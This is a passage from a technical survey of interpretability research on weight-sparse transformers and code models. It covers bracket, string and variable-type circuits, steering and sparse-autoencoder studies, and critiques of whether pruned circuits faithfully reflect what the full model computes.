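For layer 3, the replacement was a linear function of layer 2's write to the same channel. In both cases, the replacement avoided about four fifths of the damage from zero ablation. This supports the view that the parts are mostly redundant, but the simple description doesn't account for about a fifth of their effect.

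### Two predicted failures

Because the model uses an average, two kinds of input may make it fail. An extra opening bracket before a flat list should raise the average and make the list look nested. A very long nested list should lower the average and make it look flat.

The earlier numbers show both effects. The model in this example predicts `]]` when channel 1079 is above 0.5.

| Prompt | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Channel 1079 | Prediction |
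|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.995 | `]]`, correct |
| Flat list after a two-token comment, `#` and `[` | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.90 | `]]`, wrong |
| Longer nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | `]`, wrong |

For the first attack, Gao and colleagues put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` on the line above a flat list, `values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12`. Python ignores comments, so the correct completion is still `]`, but the model predicted `]]`.

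Also, none of the circuit's three steps subtracts closing brackets. By this description, a complete list earlier in the file should raise the average too, although the researchers' example uses an unmatched bracket.

In the second attack, which they call context dilution, Gao and colleagues lengthened a nested list to as many as about 70 elements. As the list grew, the activation of channel 1249 fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.1. The probability of the correct `]]` fell from around 0.8 or higher to around 0.2 or lower, and the model switched to predicting `]`.

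Dilution is the more informative test of the proposed mechanism. The comment would also cause errors in a model that summed opening brackets instead of averaging them, but extra list elements would not change that model's total. The failure on long lists and the falling activation in channel 1249 are therefore evidence that the model averages rather than sums. Both attacks also use prompts unlike those in the original task, so they test more than whether the circuit reaches its target loss.

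Attention can only average, because its weights cannot add up to more than 1. According to a listener's notes on a talk about the work, Gao and colleagues regard attention sinks as a way to approximate a sum. Suppose a sink in the averaging head gets as much attention as 100 ordinary tokens. Two brackets give 2/110, or 0.018, in a 10-token context and 2/120, or 0.017, in a 20-token context. Without the sink, doubling the context would halve the average. The average still falls to 2/300, or 0.007, in a 200-token context with the sink, so a long enough list can take it below the threshold.

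The string circuit is much less vulnerable to this problem because its head singles out one token. If the opening quote scores 8 and every other token scores 0, the quote's share of attention falls only from 0.999 to 0.97 when the number of other tokens rises from 2 to 100.

Gao and colleagues state that dilution affects the full, unpruned model as well as the extracted circuit. They also found that dilution works on dense models of similar capability. They say only that the comment attack fooled "the model", and do not report testing it on dense models.

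Dense models also fail on longer lists, so the failure is not specific to weight-sparse training. But they may not use the same averaging circuit. Lengthening a list also moves its opening brackets further from the end, and a model that gives more weight to recent tokens could fail for that reason instead.

### How isolated the circuits are

Gao and colleagues found both circuits by pruning on prompts written for each task. They hope researchers could eventually find circuits without such prompts by first working out what each node represents and then following the edges between nodes. To judge how realistic this is, they counted all the edges attached to each circuit's components, including those the circuit does not use.

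The string circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that its two neurons, query-key channel and value channel have. The researchers are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without task-specific data.

A person could trace the circuit from the embedding of `("`, which writes to channel 207. Neuron 863 reads that channel and writes to channels 460 and 985. Head 82 reads both and writes to channel 83, whose unembedding weights show which closing tokens it makes more likely.

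At every residual channel, though, the path can branch to any later layer that reads the channel. The 41 edges belong to the neurons and attention channels, so they leave out the other parts of the model that read from or write to channels 460 and 985. Someone tracing the circuit for the first time would have to check those too.

The bracket circuit is much less isolated. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The parts that the researchers left out of the simplified description, 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, have another 1,217. That is 1,500 edges in total, compared with the four shown inside the mechanism in the simplified diagram. Gao and colleagues think progress on this circuit would probably be difficult without task-specific data.

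The two counts are only roughly comparable. The larger number for brackets could come from the harder task or from differences between the two models. The researchers also do not list the six channels. If some of them are residual channels, the bracket count includes a kind of connection that the string count leaves out.

An edge outside the circuit may still matter to what a node does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed the input weights of the two quote neurons one at a time and found where the model's predictions changed on ordinary Python code. Besides channel 207, neuron 863 reads channels 294, 463 and 864. Some of its input weights matter for double quotes in other settings, such as dictionaries and function docstrings. A researcher who started from the weights might therefore find a general double-quote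 detector and see that the string task uses only one part of it.

Another result from the same study suggests that the current token alone may not be enough to interpret a weight. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while a string is still open. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked a language model to describe when this weight matters. A description that accounts for the weight's whole effect would score 1. The best description based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark can open or close a string. Letting the description also use the eight previous tokens raised the score to 0.83.

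The bracket circuit also depends on quantities that the weights do not provide. In the simplified example, the query weight of 100 and the sink score of 17 show that head 80 needs an average of about 0.14 to switch on, but not whether real Python files have averages near that value. The weights also show that layers 2 and 3 both write to channel 1249, but the researchers needed recorded activations to find that the two writes rise and fall together.

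Such measurements can come from ordinary code, without prompts designed around a known behaviour. Finding circuits without task-specific data is therefore a more modest goal than finding them from weights alone. Gao and colleagues think the string circuit could be found without task-specific data, but they did not trace it that way.

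## Tracking a variable's type, in this model and in other code models

The third circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. It comes from the same model as the bracket circuit, and they understand it less completely than the other two. In this version of the set-or-string task, the variable is always called `current`, and the model must follow it with `.add` if it was initialized as `set()` or with `+=` if it was initialized as `""`.

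### Finding a value by its variable's name

The circuit uses two attention heads:

1. **Copying the name.** In layer 4, head 73 attends to recent tokens. At the token `set()` or `""`, it copies in the embedding of `current` through value channel 8.
2. **Finding the value.** In layer 6, head 26 uses the embedding of `current` for both its query and its key. At a later `current`, it attends to the value token that received the copied name, and copies the type from there to the last position.

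Here is a five-line program with a second variable that holds a string:

```python
current = set()
label = ""
for item in items:
    label += item
    current
```

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the program has 20 tokens, including one that marks the start of the file, and head 73 divides its attention equally between the two previous tokens. On line 1, `=` and `set()` then each receive half of the signal for `current`. On line 2, `=` and `""` each receive half of the signal for `label`. The type signal is +1 on `set()`, −1 on `""` and 0 elsewhere. Head 26 gives a token a score of 12 times the amount of matching name it has received. At the final `current`, the scores are:

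| Token | Type signal | Copied name | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `=` on line 1 | 0 | 0.5 of `current` | 6 | 0.489 |
| `set()` on line 1 | +1 | 0.5 of `current` | 6 | 0.489 |
| `=` on line 2 | 0 | 0.5 of `label` | 0 | 0.001 |
| `""` on line 2 | −1 | 0.5 of `label` | 0 | 0.001 |
| Each of the other 16 | 0 | None, or 0.5 of `label` | 0 | 0.001 |

The head's average type signal is 0.488. If the head multiplies this by 4, adds the result to the logit of `.add` and subtracts it from the logit of `+=`, the probability of `.add` is 0.98. The equals sign gets half of the attention but has no type signal, so it weakens the preference for `.add` without reversing it.

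Without the copied names, every score would be 0 and every token would get a share of 0.05. The signals from `set()` and `""` would cancel, and the two completions would be equally likely.

### Why the circuit is only partly understood

The two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels. These seven channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network, including edges the circuit does not use. That is about 14 per channel, compared with about 10 for each component of the string circuit and 47 for each channel of the bracket circuit. Gao and colleagues still think this circuit may be difficult to understand without task-specific data.

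They call the computation "partially interpretable" because it does not separate into a few activations that each make sense alone. They explain what value channel 8 does but give no separate roles for the other six channels. Their description of the two steps is what they believe from inspecting the circuit, and they report no test of it like the two attacks on the bracket circuit.

One possible test is to assign the variable twice. If line 3 of the program set `current` to `""`, two value tokens would carry the same name, and head 26 would need some way to attend more to the later one, which the two steps do not explain. Another test is to rename the variable, since a different name has a different embedding and might use different query-key channels.

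### A circuit for Python docstrings

In 2023 Heimersheim and Janiak described a circuit that also copies names from one token to another. They studied a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP layers, trained on English text and Python code. The model's task was to complete a docstring, the text inside a function that documents it. For example, if a function has the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and its docstring already has lines starting with `:param load` and `:param size`, the model should predict `files` after the next `:param`.

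The model predicted the correct argument about 75% of the time. It could do this in several ways, such as counting the lines of the docstring. To isolate one method, Heimersheim and Janiak added extra arguments so that counting would give the wrong answer, and accuracy fell to 56%. They then replaced individual arguments with random words and patched the resulting activations into normal runs. This gave the following account, in which head 1.4 means head 4 of layer 1:

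1. In the function's definition, head 1.4 copies `size` to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from the comma to `files`. The token `files` now carries the name of the argument before it.
2. At the last `:param`, head 1.4 finds the word that followed the previous `:param`, which is `size`, and copies it.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match the two copies of `size`, attend to `files` and raise its logit.

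Head 1.4 therefore attends to the previous token in the definition and acts as an induction head in the docstring of the same prompt.

Heimersheim and Janiak tested a circuit of eight heads by replacing the outputs of all other heads. Accuracy was 42%, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for chance. Adding three heads to the circuit raised it to 58%. However, removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so some heads make the correct answer less likely. According to *Docstring official*, the documentation for code that reproduces the circuit, this test patched whole heads instead of the specific edges between them. The test is therefore better evidence for which heads are in the circuit than for how they connect.

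### Following a chain of assignments

A variable can also get its value from another variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs with such assignments. Each program had 17 lines, and the last line was a query for the value of one variable. For example, a program might contain `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, and end with a query for `w`. These chains of assignments had up to four steps, and other assignments in the program served as distractors. The trained model was correct on more than 99.9% of new programs.

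To find where the model stores the answer, the researchers changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from `k = 2` to `k = 7`. They then patched activations from the changed program into a run on the original and looked for places where this switched the prediction from 2 to 7.

In most programs, the value moved along the chain from one line to the next. Heads 6.5 and 7.7 handled the first step, heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 handled the second and third, and three heads in layer 11 moved the result to the last token. Head 8.3 contributed to both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model represents a value in similar ways at different points in the chain. In programs with four steps, the patching experiments traced the value only as far as the second assignment, so the account is incomplete for the longest chains.

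The researchers also repeated the experiments on versions of the model saved during training. At first the model guessed numbers almost at random, with 12% accuracy. It then learned to give the number on the first or second line, which was correct 56% of the time because longer chains tended to begin there. The general method developed later, but the first-line shortcut remained. In programs with the answer on line 1, changing the activation at the last token after only the first layers still changed the prediction more than 80% of the time. A model can therefore solve nearly every example of a task using different mechanisms for different examples.

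Wu and colleagues found that numbers and variable names occupy separate parts of the residual stream. From the stream's principal components (the combinations of channels that vary most), they selected 10 that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the name. Swapping only the number components changed the answer as expected in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name components did so in 87.08%. This is strong evidence about what these components represent, but each one can combine all 512 residual channels, whereas in the sparse code model a single channel can be enough to track a variable's type.

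None of these programs repeatedly swaps values between variables. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) tested models on such swaps, using transcripts of Python sessions. Transformers solved the task only when the training transcripts often revealed the variables' values. DeltaNet, a network that updates a fixed-size memory at each token, learned it reliably. Only one of its heads, in layer 12, consistently set its update strength, β, to 2. For a key vector k of length 1, this multiplies the memory by I − 2kkᵀ, a reflection that can exchange two stored values.

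### Steering the types that a code model predicts

Researchers have studied how larger models handle variable types by changing the models' activations. Python and TypeScript let programmers state a variable's type, as in `def palindrome(s: str)`. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, removed one such annotation from real code and had StarCoderBase, a code model with 1 or 7 billion parameters, fill it in. They started with files where the model gave the right type, then made edits that don't change the program's behaviour, such as renaming variables, until the model gave a wrong one. In one file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`.

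From many such pairs they calculated a steering vector for each layer:

steering vector = average of (residual vector in the original file − residual vector in the edited file)

Both residual vectors come from the last token before the prediction. For example, if the differences in two pairs are (2, 0) and (2, 2), the steering vector is (2, 1). The researchers added the vectors at five neighbouring layers while the model processed edited files from other programs. They also tried random vectors, because any disturbance might happen to produce the right answer. These are the results for Python with the smaller model:

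| Edits that caused the error | Corrected by steering | Corrected by a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming types | 90% | 10% |
| Deleting other annotations | 48% | 20% |
| Renaming variables | 24% | 17% |
| All three kinds | 36% | 16% |

Vectors calculated from TypeScript corrected 85% of the Python errors caused by renaming types, and vectors from Python corrected 77% of the equivalent TypeScript errors, so the vectors represent something more general than one language's syntax. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a reliable way of predicting types, but that the edits prevent it from recognising when to use it.

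This explanation fits the results for renamed types better than those for renamed variables, where steering was only slightly better than a random vector. A name like `config` may be evidence that the variable is a dictionary, and applying the same vector to every file cannot restore evidence about a particular variable. The test set contained only files that the model got wrong, so the results do not show how many correct predictions the same vectors would make wrong.

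### Names that contradict the code

In the sparse model's circuit, `current` works as a label for finding the right value. In larger models, the meaning of a name can also affect the answer. For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues wrote 45 short Python functions and made two variants of each, one with a misleading name or comment, such as "odd" in a function that tests for even numbers, and one with changed code.

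The researchers asked four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict what each function returns. Accuracy averaged 39.7 percentage points lower when the words contradicted the code, and many of the wrong answers followed the words. The drop would probably be smaller for a random sample of functions, because they kept only examples that caused a conflict for at least one model.

To trace the conflict, they patched the whole residual vector at one token and one layer at a time. They measured how far each patch moved the model's preference towards the answer it gave on the other prompt, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch. The effects appeared in three places:

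| Location | Layer with the largest effect | Median effect |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | About 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

In half of the runs, at most one token in between had a substantial effect. In the even-or-odd example, that token was the `0` in the code that tests whether a number is even. The pattern was similar when the models wrote unit tests, so it does not depend on asking them for the output directly. But patching a whole residual vector shows only where the information is, not which heads or neurons put it there.

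### Sparse autoencoders and code

Researchers can look for more specific directions with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into sparse features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for features related to code correctness in Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model wrote solutions to short Python problems, and a solution counted as correct if it passed three tests.

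The best feature for detecting wrong solutions caught 98.5% of them, and 70.3% of the solutions it flagged were wrong. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.821. If two thirds of all solutions were wrong, flagging every one would give an F1 score of 0.80, only slightly less. The chance that a wrong solution scored higher than a correct one was only about 0.6, and guessing would give 0.5.

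Tahimic and Cheng then tested whether a different feature affected the code. Adding its direction to the residual stream fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. They also edited the weights to remove the part of each layer's output that lies along this direction. If the direction is (1, 0), for example, a neuron that used to write (3, 2) now writes (0, 2). The edit broke 83.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. Working code often turned into comments or nothing, so the model may need this direction to write any code, correct or not.

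*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters represented the roles variables play in code. The study used 11 roles from research on how people understand programs. For example, a "gatherer" accumulates values, as in `total += x`, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far, such as a running maximum. The researchers labelled variables with these roles in 126,926 files of real code.

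A linear classifier on the whole residual vector ranked a variable with a given role above one without it about 91% of the time. The best single autoencoder feature did so 72% to 78% of the time, and combining 64 features raised this to 85% to 88%. Much of the information about a variable's role is therefore available in the models, but no single feature captures it well. Renaming the variables hardly affected the classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers did not depend mainly on names.

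A harder test used edits that removed a variable's role. The classifiers usually scored the original code higher than the edited code, but they still assigned the old role to 68–71% of the edited variables. They may therefore respond partly to code that usually accompanies a role.

Vasson and colleagues also tried to control the roles while three Gemma models wrote programs. Removing a feature often removed the role. In the largest model, this happened in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. When the researchers required working code, features had no clear advantage over random directions across the three models. North and colleagues (2025), whom Vasson and colleagues cite, found that the same attention heads carry information about variable types in three programming languages.

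### What each method could find in the same program

The five-line program shows how much detail these methods can provide. Suppose a dense model and the sparse model both predict `.add` after the last `current`, using the same two steps. A researcher could learn different things with each method:

| Method | What it could find | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a sparse model's weights | The channels that copy the name, match it and carry the type | How much each connection matters on ordinary code |
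| Patching attention heads | One head that acts at `set()` and another that acts at the last token | Which channels inside the heads carry the name and the type |
| Patching the residual stream | The type at `set()` in early layers and at the last token in later ones | Which heads moved it |
| Adding a steering vector | A direction that makes `.add` more likely | Whether the model normally uses that direction |
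| Training a classifier on activations | A direction that distinguishes sets from strings | Whether any later layer reads it |

Only the first method identifies individual connections that a person can follow, and it requires a small model trained for this purpose with a lot of compute. The others work on models that people already use, and all except the classifier show how changing an activation affects the output. Abdelsalam and colleagues propose using the positions they found to choose which heads and neurons to test next. This would narrow the search, but the weights of those components would still be dense.

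## Whether the pruned circuits are what the model computes

Gao and colleagues found their three hand-interpreted circuits by searching for a small set of nodes with a low task loss. The search also determines which nodes are ablated, and ablating them could let the model reach the answer in a way it normally does not. In February 2026, Jacob Drori, an Anthropic fellow, presented evidence of this problem in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, the replication on simple English stories.

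Earlier work on image recognition had already given reason for suspicion, because researchers got good results by masking networks with random weights. The weights were untrained, so the results must have come from the choice of mask. One reader of Drori's post compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a network with random weights contains small subnetworks that train well on their own. The reader withdrew the comparison after Drori pointed out that those subnetworks still need training, whereas the masked networks kept their random weights.

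### What Drori replicated

Drori pruned one dense model and three weight-sparse models on three tasks:

| Task | Example prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when leo ran to the beach," | "he" |
| Indirect object | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him" |
| Questions | "why do you want that key" | "?" |

Drori mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, though the result was weaker on the question task. The models ranged from 0.5 million to 1.4 million nonzero weights, so the comparison was looser than that of Gao and colleagues, who matched their models' pretraining loss.

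The circuits also looked interpretable. In the question circuit, one attention head has a value channel that is positive on words such as "do" and "why" and negative on pronouns. Its keys get smaller through the sentence, so the head attends more to earlier words. The head's output is therefore positive for "do you" and negative for "you do". But Drori suspected that this explanation is missing something, because the keys shrink only roughly with position.

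### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori changed the answers in the pronoun task to test whether pruning could produce a circuit for something the model had never learned. The target was now "is" after a male name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is", and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, equivalent to a probability of about 0.95 for the target. The loss covered the whole vocabulary, so the circuit had to make the target more likely than every other token, including the pronouns.

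This is possible partly because there are so many possible circuits. A two-layer model of width 1,024 has about 22,500 nodes if it is laid out like the Python models, and there are about 10⁹⁸ ways to choose 30 of them.

The search can also produce a behaviour by removing one of two nodes that cancel out. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the logit of "is" after a male name, and another subtracts 4. In the full model, they have no combined effect. If pruning removes the second neuron, the first makes the circuit predict "is". The first neuron and its weights are part of the full model, but the circuit predicts "is" only because the second neuron is missing. A reply to Drori's post described such cancellation and reported similar problems with pruning in another line of research.

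The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori found this somewhat reassuring, since circuit size helps to distinguish a real behaviour from a nonsense one. But a threefold difference is small, so a circuit's size is hard to judge without a nonsense version of the same task. For the string circuit in the Python model, such a control could require an unrelated token after each kind of quote. If the control needed far more than 12 nodes, the small size of the real circuit would be better evidence that it reflects what the model computes.

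### Missing attention and changed roles

Even on the real tasks, some circuits worked differently from the full model. One pronoun circuit uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. But the circuit contains none of the head's query or key channels, so there the head attends equally to every token.

The circuit still works because its value channels are active on names and almost inactive on other words. Suppose a value channel is 1 on "rita" and 0 on the other six tokens of "when rita went to the woods,". If the head attends equally to all seven tokens, it passes on a signal of 1/7 (about 0.14), which is weak but comes only from the name. According to Drori, the full model could not have used this mechanism. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the head averages over the sentence, when in the full model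 it looks up the name.

Drori also found nodes whose activations had different meanings before and after pruning:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1651, layer 0 | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output 244, layer 1 | At the last token, positive only if the first name is female | At the last token, unrelated to the first name |
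| MLP output 1455, layer 1 | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | At the last token, unrelated to whether the sentence is a question |

Pruning does not alter the weights, but it can change a node's activation by ablating its inputs. For example, suppose a node receives +1 from one neuron on any name and −1 from another on female names. Its total is 1 on male names and 0 on female names. Without the first neuron, the totals are 0 and −1. This would produce the change in node 1651, and it would be fairly harmless because the difference between male and female names stays the same. The other two cases are more serious because, at the last token, those nodes in the full model do not carry the information that the circuit uses to choose its answer.

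### One hundred pruning runs

A circuit can also match the model on the prompts used for pruning and then fail on slightly different ones. In the indirect-object task, Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people had different genders. Two rules give the right answer on all such prompts:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him", correct | "him", correct |
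| "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" | "her", correct | "her", correct |
| "when leo went to the shop, peter urged" | "him", correct | "her", wrong |

Drori tested a sparse model of width 3,072 and compared only the probabilities of "him" and "her". The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the genders differed and 0.81 when they were the same. The second rule would give the correct pronoun a probability close to 0 on same-gender prompts, so the full model must mainly use the first. It may use the second rule a little, which could explain part of the drop on same-gender prompts.

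Drori then pruned this model 100 times, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15, the target Gao and colleagues use. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near 0 on same-gender prompts, so they had kept only the second rule. Pruning on both kinds of prompt would have ruled these circuits out, but researchers cannot always predict which shortcuts their prompts allow.

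Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, a dense model, and then deliberately searched for a different one by penalizing reuse of the first circuit's edges. The edges in this study connect whole attention heads and MLP layers, and there are about 32,500 of them. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, but both got every answer right.

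Chen and colleagues conclude that a model contains many valid mechanisms for the same task, so researchers should not treat any one circuit as *the* mechanism. Drori's results suggest another explanation, that some circuits work only when the rest of the model is missing. Chen and colleagues also used zero ablation, and one of their results leaves this possibility open. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 removes only 96 of the second circuit's edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below chance. Either those shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when other edges are also removed.

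### The normalisation loophole

Part of the problem is that transformers normalise the residual vector before they use it. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the residual stream, which makes the vector smaller. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left.

Suppose ten nodes each write 0.1 to the channel that favours the correct answer, for a total of 1, and three other channels each hold 3. The root-mean-square of (1, 3, 3, 3) is 2.65, so the useful channel is 0.38 after normalisation. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and sets everything else to zero, the vector becomes (0.1, 0, 0, 0) and its root-mean-square is 0.05. The useful channel is then 2 after normalisation, about five times its original value, even though the circuit keeps only a tenth of the original signal.

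Drori closed this loophole by running the full model on each batch, saving the numbers it divided by, and using them in the pruned model. In the example, the single node would then give only 0.1/2.65, or 0.04. Freezing the normalisation led to much larger circuits at the same task loss, so the original circuits had depended heavily on the amplification.

In the model of width 3,072, circuits with frozen normalisation were more faithful on same-gender prompts. In the model of width 1,024, they were less faithful, which surprised Drori. One possible reason is that Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected every run. Drori still considers freezing the right approach, though not a complete solution.

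Zhang used a related correction on image classifiers. In the masked model, each normalisation step divides by its own scale or the full model's, whichever is larger, so it cannot amplify a signal more than the full model does. Zhang measured how well the finished circuits agreed with their models beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without the correction, agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model, but only from 0.74 to about 0.70 for models with 90% of their weights removed. Leaving out the correction would therefore have made the pruned models' circuits look smaller relative to the dense model's.

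It is unknown whether a similar bias affects the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found. Their models also normalise the residual vector. Their method fits a scale to each circuit's final logits, so the circuits could amplify a weak signal at the last step even with the normalisation frozen.

### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a test introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The test starts with a precise hypothesis that matches parts of a model to steps a person can understand. For the string circuit, the hypothesis might be that channel 460 at the opening quote represents the type of quote, and that nodes outside the circuit are irrelevant. If this is right, two kinds of replacement should not affect the model's performance:

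1. **Values with the same meaning.** On a double-quoted prompt, the researcher can replace the value of channel 460 with its value from any other double-quoted prompt.
2. **Irrelevant values.** The researcher can replace the activation of any node outside the circuit with its activation on a random input.

The algorithm works backwards from the output towards the input, making every replacement that the hypothesis allows. It draws new inputs as it goes, so a single prediction may combine activations from many texts. The researcher then compares average performance with that of the intact model. If the hypothesis leaves out an important node, some replacements will bring in the wrong information and performance will drop. Redwood Research notes that a wrong hypothesis can still pass, because the test only checks which inputs the model treats as equivalent.

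Mean ablation is a weaker version of the second replacement. In the earlier example, a neuron has an activation of 4 inside strings, 0 elsewhere and 0.4 on average. Suppose the circuit leaves this neuron out but includes a later neuron that switches on, and spoils the answer, whenever the first neuron's activation is above 2. Mean ablation holds the activation at 0.4, so the later neuron never switches on and the circuit looks complete. With random replacements, the activation is 4 about a tenth of the time, and the resulting errors show that the circuit depends on a node it left out.

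Redwood Research argues that a test should measure whether a node carries relevant information, not whether the model would work without the node. Replacing the node's activation with its value on a randomly chosen input breaks the link to the current input but keeps the activation in its usual range. Mean ablation may set the node to a value it never takes, and both mean and zero ablation remove variation that the rest of the model normally has to handle.

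In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the second replacement alone was a much harder test than mean ablation. Their circuits also often fail the first replacement, because the exact size of an activation can matter. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm a circuit much more often than they help it, so the method is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. They also rely on the removal test, in which ablating the circuit made the full model much worse at the task.

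The argument about unusual activations is convincing for random ablations, but pruning searches for ablations that lower the loss. Drori's nonsense circuit shows how well this search can succeed, at least with zero ablation. The removal test should detect a nonsense circuit, because the full model does not perform the nonsense task and so has no performance to lose. But it could miss a circuit like the one for pronouns. If the full model uses the same value channels, ablating them will hurt its performance even though the circuit leaves out the attention pattern.

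Gao and colleagues found that good scores were substantially easier to get with activation patching within pairs of prompts than with mean ablation. Patching within pairs misses whatever the two prompts share. Mean ablation is therefore the stricter test of the two, though it is less strict than causal scrubbing.

Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits. One commenter on the post was surprised, because their group had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller ones. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. Drori did not repeat the nonsense task or the other tests with mean ablation. The zero-ablation tests show that a small circuit with a low loss can be unfaithful, but not how often this happens with the method used on the Python model.

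Measuring faithfulness directly is also difficult. Drori ablated each node of a model separately, ranked the nodes by how much the task loss rose, and checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes had no clear meaning and were active on almost all text, and Drori suspects that they mainly keep other activations within their normal range. A circuit that leaves out such nodes may still describe the important steps correctly.

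### Evidence from the unpruned Python model

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. Every edge in a pruned circuit is still a nonzero weight in the full model, and a zero weight rules out a direct connection. But pruning can misidentify which connections matter and what the nodes do when the whole model is running.

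However, the main evidence that sparse training helps is the smaller size of the circuits, and pruning produced those circuits, so the criticism also casts some doubt on the 16-fold difference in size. Drori suggests choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models.

Of the three hand-interpreted circuits, the one for counting brackets has the best independent support. One of its heads attends equally to every token, the same pattern that pruning wrongly produced in Drori's pronoun circuit. But the description of the bracket circuit led to a prediction that the unpruned model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as the activation of channel 1249 fell. That prediction would probably have failed if the pattern were an artefact of pruning. The test supports the averaging step and its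 link to the answer, but not every detail of the circuit.

The constant-query test on ordinary code makes it unlikely that pruning removed an important part of the string circuit's query, but it does not test the rest of the circuit in the same way.

The account of how the model tracks a variable's type has less support, because it comes from inspecting the circuit and has not predicted any new errors. Gao and colleagues did not interpret the circuits for the other 17 tasks by hand, so there is no detailed description of them to test. The small size of these circuits shows that few nodes are enough for each task when the others are mean-ablated, but the full model may use those nodes differently.

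### Later pruning methods

Zhang's work on image classifiers, first posted in March 2026, addresses some of these problems by limiting normalisation and training each circuit on the model's own decisions. A circuit could still reach the same decisions in a different way from the model.

Zhang tested the circuits without ablating the rest of the model. The first step was to remove 70% of an image classifier's weights at once, which made it worse at recognising many classes. Zhang then restored some of the missing weights inside one class's circuit and measured how much of the damage this repaired. With the main method for choosing which weights to remove, restoring weights from a class's own circuit undid 93% of the total damage. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%.

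For the class "American alligator", accuracy fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92% when the weights in its circuit were restored. These circuits therefore contain weights that the model needs for each class. But like the removal test, this result does not show that the circuits work the same way inside the full model as they do alone.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrains the model so that a behaviour depends on fewer parts. It alternates between removing parts and retraining, and backtracks if the circuit fails checks of faithfulness and general ability on new data. Across four behaviours and eight models, the circuits were smaller than those from a standard attribution method in 30 of 32 cases, by an average factor of 8.1. The same search without changes to the weights did worse than the attribution method in 29 of 32 cases.

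Smaller circuits are easier to test thoroughly because the number of node pairs grows roughly with the square of a circuit's size. Testing every pair in the larger circuits would take a median of 55 times as many ablations as in the smaller ones. But a condensed circuit describes the retrained model, so researchers have to check separately whether it also describes the original. *Circuit Condensation* includes such a check.

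One reply to Drori's post proposed letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, so the circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination of ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies this idea to a dense model and gives some reason to doubt the circuits that most other methods find.

Drori expected attribution graphs to be more faithful than pruned circuits. These graphs trace how features influence one another on a given prompt, and the methods that simplify them do not directly minimise the task loss. But attribution graphs can also mislead, because many of them use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers at once. Suppose a model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both results by connecting A directly to B and to C, which hides C's dependence on B.

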